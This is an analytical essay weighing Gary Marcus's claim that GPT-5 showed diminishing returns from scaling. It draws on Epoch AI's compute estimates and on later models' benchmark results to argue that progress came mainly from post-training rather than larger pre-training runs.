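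Marcus offered little evidence about how GPT-5 plays chess. He wrote that Mathieu Acher, his "go-to source" on the subject, had quickly confirmed that the model "still struggles with following the rules", and that a Tufts professor had sent him a conversation in which GPT-5 got lost in a simple chess problem. In the essay, he did not report how many illegal moves GPT-5 made per game, or whether the fast model or the reasoning model was playing. Marcus claimed that GPT-5 failed in the same ways as its predecessors, but without a rate of illegal moves, readers cannot tell whether it was as bad as they were or much better but still imperfect.

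Marcus's underlying point about design is sound. An ordinary chess program never plays an illegal move, because it works out the legal moves from the rules and chooses among them. An LLM on its own has no such guarantee, even if it rarely plays an illegal move. It can get one by calling a chess program, but the combination is a hybrid of the kind Marcus recommends. LLMs have since become much better at following rules in unfamiliar settings more generally. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in interactive environments where it has to explore and discover the goal, and ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100%.

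## Whether GPT-5 showed that scaling had diminishing returns

When Marcus wrote in the New York Times that scaling had "lost steam", he cited Grok 4 and Llama 4 as well as GPT-5. The three models together are better evidence for his claim than GPT-5 alone. OpenAI, xAI and Meta could all afford enormous amounts of computing power and had staked a great deal on it. If all three released models within five months of each other that seemed only moderately better than their predecessors, bad management at one company can't be the explanation, and the cause would more likely be the method they shared.

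### Two meanings of diminishing returns

Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute cuts a model's prediction error by 10%. A company that trains models for $1 million, $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion then gets errors of 100, 90, 81 and 73. The first improvement costs an extra $9 million and the second an extra $90 million, so each dollar achieves about an eleventh as much as before. Yet the scaling law has held perfectly. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, calls this pattern "log-linear returns" in a post quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

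Nobody disputes diminishing returns of this kind. Marcus's claim that scaling has become less effective is stronger. For it to be true, the next tenfold increase in compute would have to cut the error by, say, 3% instead of 10%. Showing this requires measuring the gap between two models that differ mainly in compute.

Marcus's complaint that Grok 4 was only moderately better than Grok 2 doesn't show whether the scaling law has failed. Grok 4 had 100 times as much training, but that is only two tenfold increases, which would cut the error by 19% in the example above. A user might well call that moderate. Prediction error is also a poor guide to how useful a model feels.

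### Why GPT-5 was not a test of scaling

The main objection to Marcus is that OpenAI didn't scale GPT-5 up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, a large model it had released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) calls the exact numbers uncertain but says GPT-5 very likely used less. Each earlier whole-number GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before.

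According to Epoch, OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made extra post-training far more productive. In Epoch's rough illustration, if GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, the new techniques could match its performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch warns that the saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks. The $22 million total is not an estimate of what GPT-5 cost.

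The same figures show that OpenAI should have spent its next dollar on post-training. Epoch reckons that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. Tripling a $2 million post-training stage costs another $4 million, compared with another $400 million for a $200 million pre-training stage.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the data and the computing power for experiments, all of which are harder to find for a bigger model. OpenAI was also under pressure from rivals, especially Anthropic, whose models had been beating OpenAI's at coding.

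OpenAI probably didn't have enough chips to train a GPT-5 with 100 times GPT-4's computing power. Leaked data suggest that it trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that Nvidia's newer H100 chips are about three times as good, so a hundredfold increase would take some 800,000 of them running for months. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, which it also needed to run ChatGPT. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that even in December 2025, the world's largest data centre could complete only a little over 20 such runs a month. A run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would have occupied it for nearly five months.

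GPT-5 therefore can't show what happens when OpenAI trains a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute, because OpenAI didn't train one. Much of the company's research budget pays for experiments, whereas the scaling laws describe what happens when a developer puts more compute into the training run itself. This weakens a reply Marcus could make, that OpenAI was still spending heavily. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research computing at about $5 billion in 2024 and projected $9 billion for 2025, and its *Our latest work* reports in November 2026 that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year.

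### GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and Llama 4

GPT-4.5 is better evidence for Marcus, because OpenAI did scale it up. Epoch thinks it was probably an earlier attempt at GPT-5. If so, OpenAI built the bigger model people were waiting for and decided it wasn't good enough to be called GPT-5. GPT-4.5 was poorly received. You told Transformer that he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and regarded this as "a big disaster".

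In its estimates of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI puts the GPT-4.5 training run at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Compared with the leaked figures for GPT-4, and counting an H100 as three A100s, that is roughly 5 to 20 times GPT-4's compute. A full generation was a 100-fold increase, or two tenfold steps, so GPT-4.5 was about half a generation ahead, consistent with its name. Even if the scaling law held perfectly, the model would have disappointed anyone hoping for another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

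OpenAI's decision to focus on post-training is also evidence of diminishing returns, since the company had good reason to keep scaling pre-training if that had been the best use of its chips. But the decision shows only that post-training had become the better investment. Returns to pre-training could have been as good as ever and still have been lower than those of a technique that gave the same gain at a hundredth of the cost. Altman gave another reason, which Mowshowitz quotes in *The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*. He said OpenAI had a "big GPU crunch" and, if it had made "another giant model", could not have served everyone who wanted to use it. That explanation is convenient for OpenAI, but it is consistent with You's estimate of how few chips the company had to spare.

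Grok 4 is harder to dismiss as evidence of diminishing returns, because xAI spent heavily on training it. Epoch puts the training cost at around $500 million. Transformer reports that Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any other model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result", while other companies had invested in better algorithms. If he is right, Grok 4 shows that a company can't make up for weaker methods with compute alone. That weakens the business case for relying on scaling alone, but it doesn't show how much worse Grok 4 would have been with less compute, which is what the scaling laws are about.

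The same goes for Llama 4. Epoch notes that its largest version, Behemoth, used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating other companies' best models. Most of the leading models of that period, including o3, stayed below that threshold. Marcus can therefore argue that two and a half years of progress owed little to bigger training runs, while his opponents can argue that scaling could hardly have failed in years when the leading models barely used it.

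### Arguments over a plateau

OpenAI's leaders responded to critics in WIRED in October 2025. They said that GPT-5's gains had come from reinforcement learning and that much larger data centres were still to come. They also made a testable prediction that GPT-6 would be "significantly better". When Marcus's name came up, Altman replied, "Is that a real question?", which did not address his argument.

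Outside OpenAI, Newport and the computer scientist Michael Rovatsos both saw signs of a plateau in GPT-5. Newport thought that bigger pre-training runs were yielding less and less, and that the improvements from post-training were too narrow to produce further large leaps. Marcus told him that he did not hear many companies saying "that 2025 models are a lot more useful to them than 2024 models".

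The policy writer Dean Ball disagreed, arguing that models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025, from GPT-4 Turbo to o3, than between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and that people who saw a slowdown were "fooling themselves". Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed that OpenAI had botched and overhyped the release, but he thought people were judging GPT-5 as though OpenAI had greatly scaled it up. He compared the reaction to the panic over the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, when many people concluded from a good but ordinary model that China had caught up. He thought people were now concluding from another good model that progress had stopped.

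Mowshowitz worried most about the reaction in Washington. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, reported that people there who barely used AI were already asking him what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". Mowshowitz feared that officials would stop preparing for AGI and loosen controls on chip sales to China. He also admitted that the officials he was criticising had favoured chip exports long before August, so GPT-5 was more a talking point for them than the reason for their position.

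Newport and Ball were partly addressing different questions. They could both be right if larger pre-training runs were no longer worth the cost but models were improving fast by other means. Their actual disagreement was about future progress, since Newport expected post-training to bring only modest improvements.

### Progress since GPT-5

That expectation has turned out to be wrong. Phan and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025) introduced an exam of very hard academic questions, and the best model at the time scored 8% on the full set. By GPT-5's release, the leading scores were a little over 40%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

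The Remote Labor Index is more relevant to Marcus's remark about usefulness. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) found that the best agent managed this 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's November figures put Fable 5.2 at 41.3%.

AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions with three terms each. Computer scientists had assumed that any general method would take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI released a refutation with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) followed with another, and an internal Claude model had found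 its core algorithm with no human input. In his New York Times article, Marcus had described LLMs as "souped-up statistical regurgitation machines". No text contained this algorithm for a model to regurgitate, and most experts had believed that no such algorithm existed.

His complaint about reliability has held up better. The testing firm Artificial Analysis tests what models do when they don't know a fact. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4% in the firm's October tests, so frequent guessing is avoidable in LLMs, but GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the best models available, still guesses often.

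For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models could do much of the work but still needed supervision. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

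### How much of the progress came from scale

Better models do not by themselves show that the scaling hypothesis is right, because companies changed their methods as well as their budgets. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" without separating their contributions.

There seems to be no public estimate of GPT-6's training compute in FLOP, but reports of its hardware allow a rough one. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, says OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Each does about two and a half times as many operations a second as an H100, so the cluster matched at least 250,000 H100s. That is 2.5 to 6 times as powerful as the cluster Epoch estimated for GPT-4.5. If OpenAI used 100,000 of the chips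 for as long as it took to train GPT-4.5, GPT-6 had roughly 30 to 50 times GPT-4's training compute. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the run lasted or how much of it was reinforcement learning.

Although these numbers are rough, Epoch was probably right to predict that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5, so OpenAI had not given up on scale. But if compute had kept growing a hundredfold per generation, GPT-6 would have used 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. It actually used a tiny fraction of that. Most of the progress since 2023 must therefore have come from something besides raw compute, such as better training methods and data.

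Marcus was right that companies needed a new idea, but they also scaled up that idea, reinforcement learning, by using more compute. This blurs the distinction between new methods and scaling. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that costs a hundredth as much as pre-training would match its cost in eight months, and further increases would no longer be cheap.

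Gains from reinforcement learning should be largest where a computer can check the answers, but GPT-6's results only partly fit this expectation. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored 166 on Epoch's index of general capability, compared with 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering, where computers can also check answers by running tests, it scored 164, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

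### What Marcus says now

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) rejected the AGI label the same day but called the model "pretty impressive" and noted that several reports suggested a genuine advance. Marcus credited symbolic methods for part of that advance. ARC Prize had found that in the unfamiliar environments of its ARC-AGI-3 test, Astra wrote itself compact symbolic notes recording where things were and which control did what. Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, found this "*extraordinarily* vindicating".

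This only partly vindicates Marcus. In AlphaGo, his example from 2022, engineers had built the symbolic search into the program. Astra appears to write its own symbols, much as a person takes notes while solving a puzzle. If it learned to do so in training, a neural network learned what Marcus thought designers would have to supply. He may still be right about the design, because, as he also pointed out, outsiders know little about how the system works. The harness, the software that connects a model to its task, may matter. In ARC Prize's results, Astra scored 63% on the test with one harness and 99% with another.

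Marcus called the robustness of this ability "THE key question". He expected Astra to do best where answers can be verified and to run into "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks. Two months later, Epoch tested the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on real work, and the results supported his prediction about open-ended tasks.

His emphasis has since moved away from scaling laws. Six days after the hot take, *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) called for a public boycott, arguing that the leading companies were doing something "irreversible and incredibly dangerous" with no serious plan for the risks, although Marcus said he did not worry much about extinction. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), published on 13 November, made a mainly financial case. It argued that companies using similar techniques and data can't keep a lead or make much profit, and cited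 a report that the Claude 5.5 models alone cost $10 billion to develop. It still called LLMs unreliable and poor at following instructions, but didn't mention neurosymbolic AI.

In the November post, Marcus also makes a different argument about returns than he did about GPT-5. He now allows that the models may be improving, but says that they "may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested". That could be true even if every scaling law holds, because under those laws each further gain is more expensive. Whether it is true depends on what customers will pay, which benchmarks don't measure.

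Marcus admits in the post that he had not expected high valuations to last so long, but he thought the bubble was finally popping. He wrote that Anthropic had hoped for a $2 trillion valuation when it went public and would now be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. Anthropic went public six days later at a price that implied a valuation of almost exactly $1.5 trillion, based on the first-day figures in the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). The shares dipped below that price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion.
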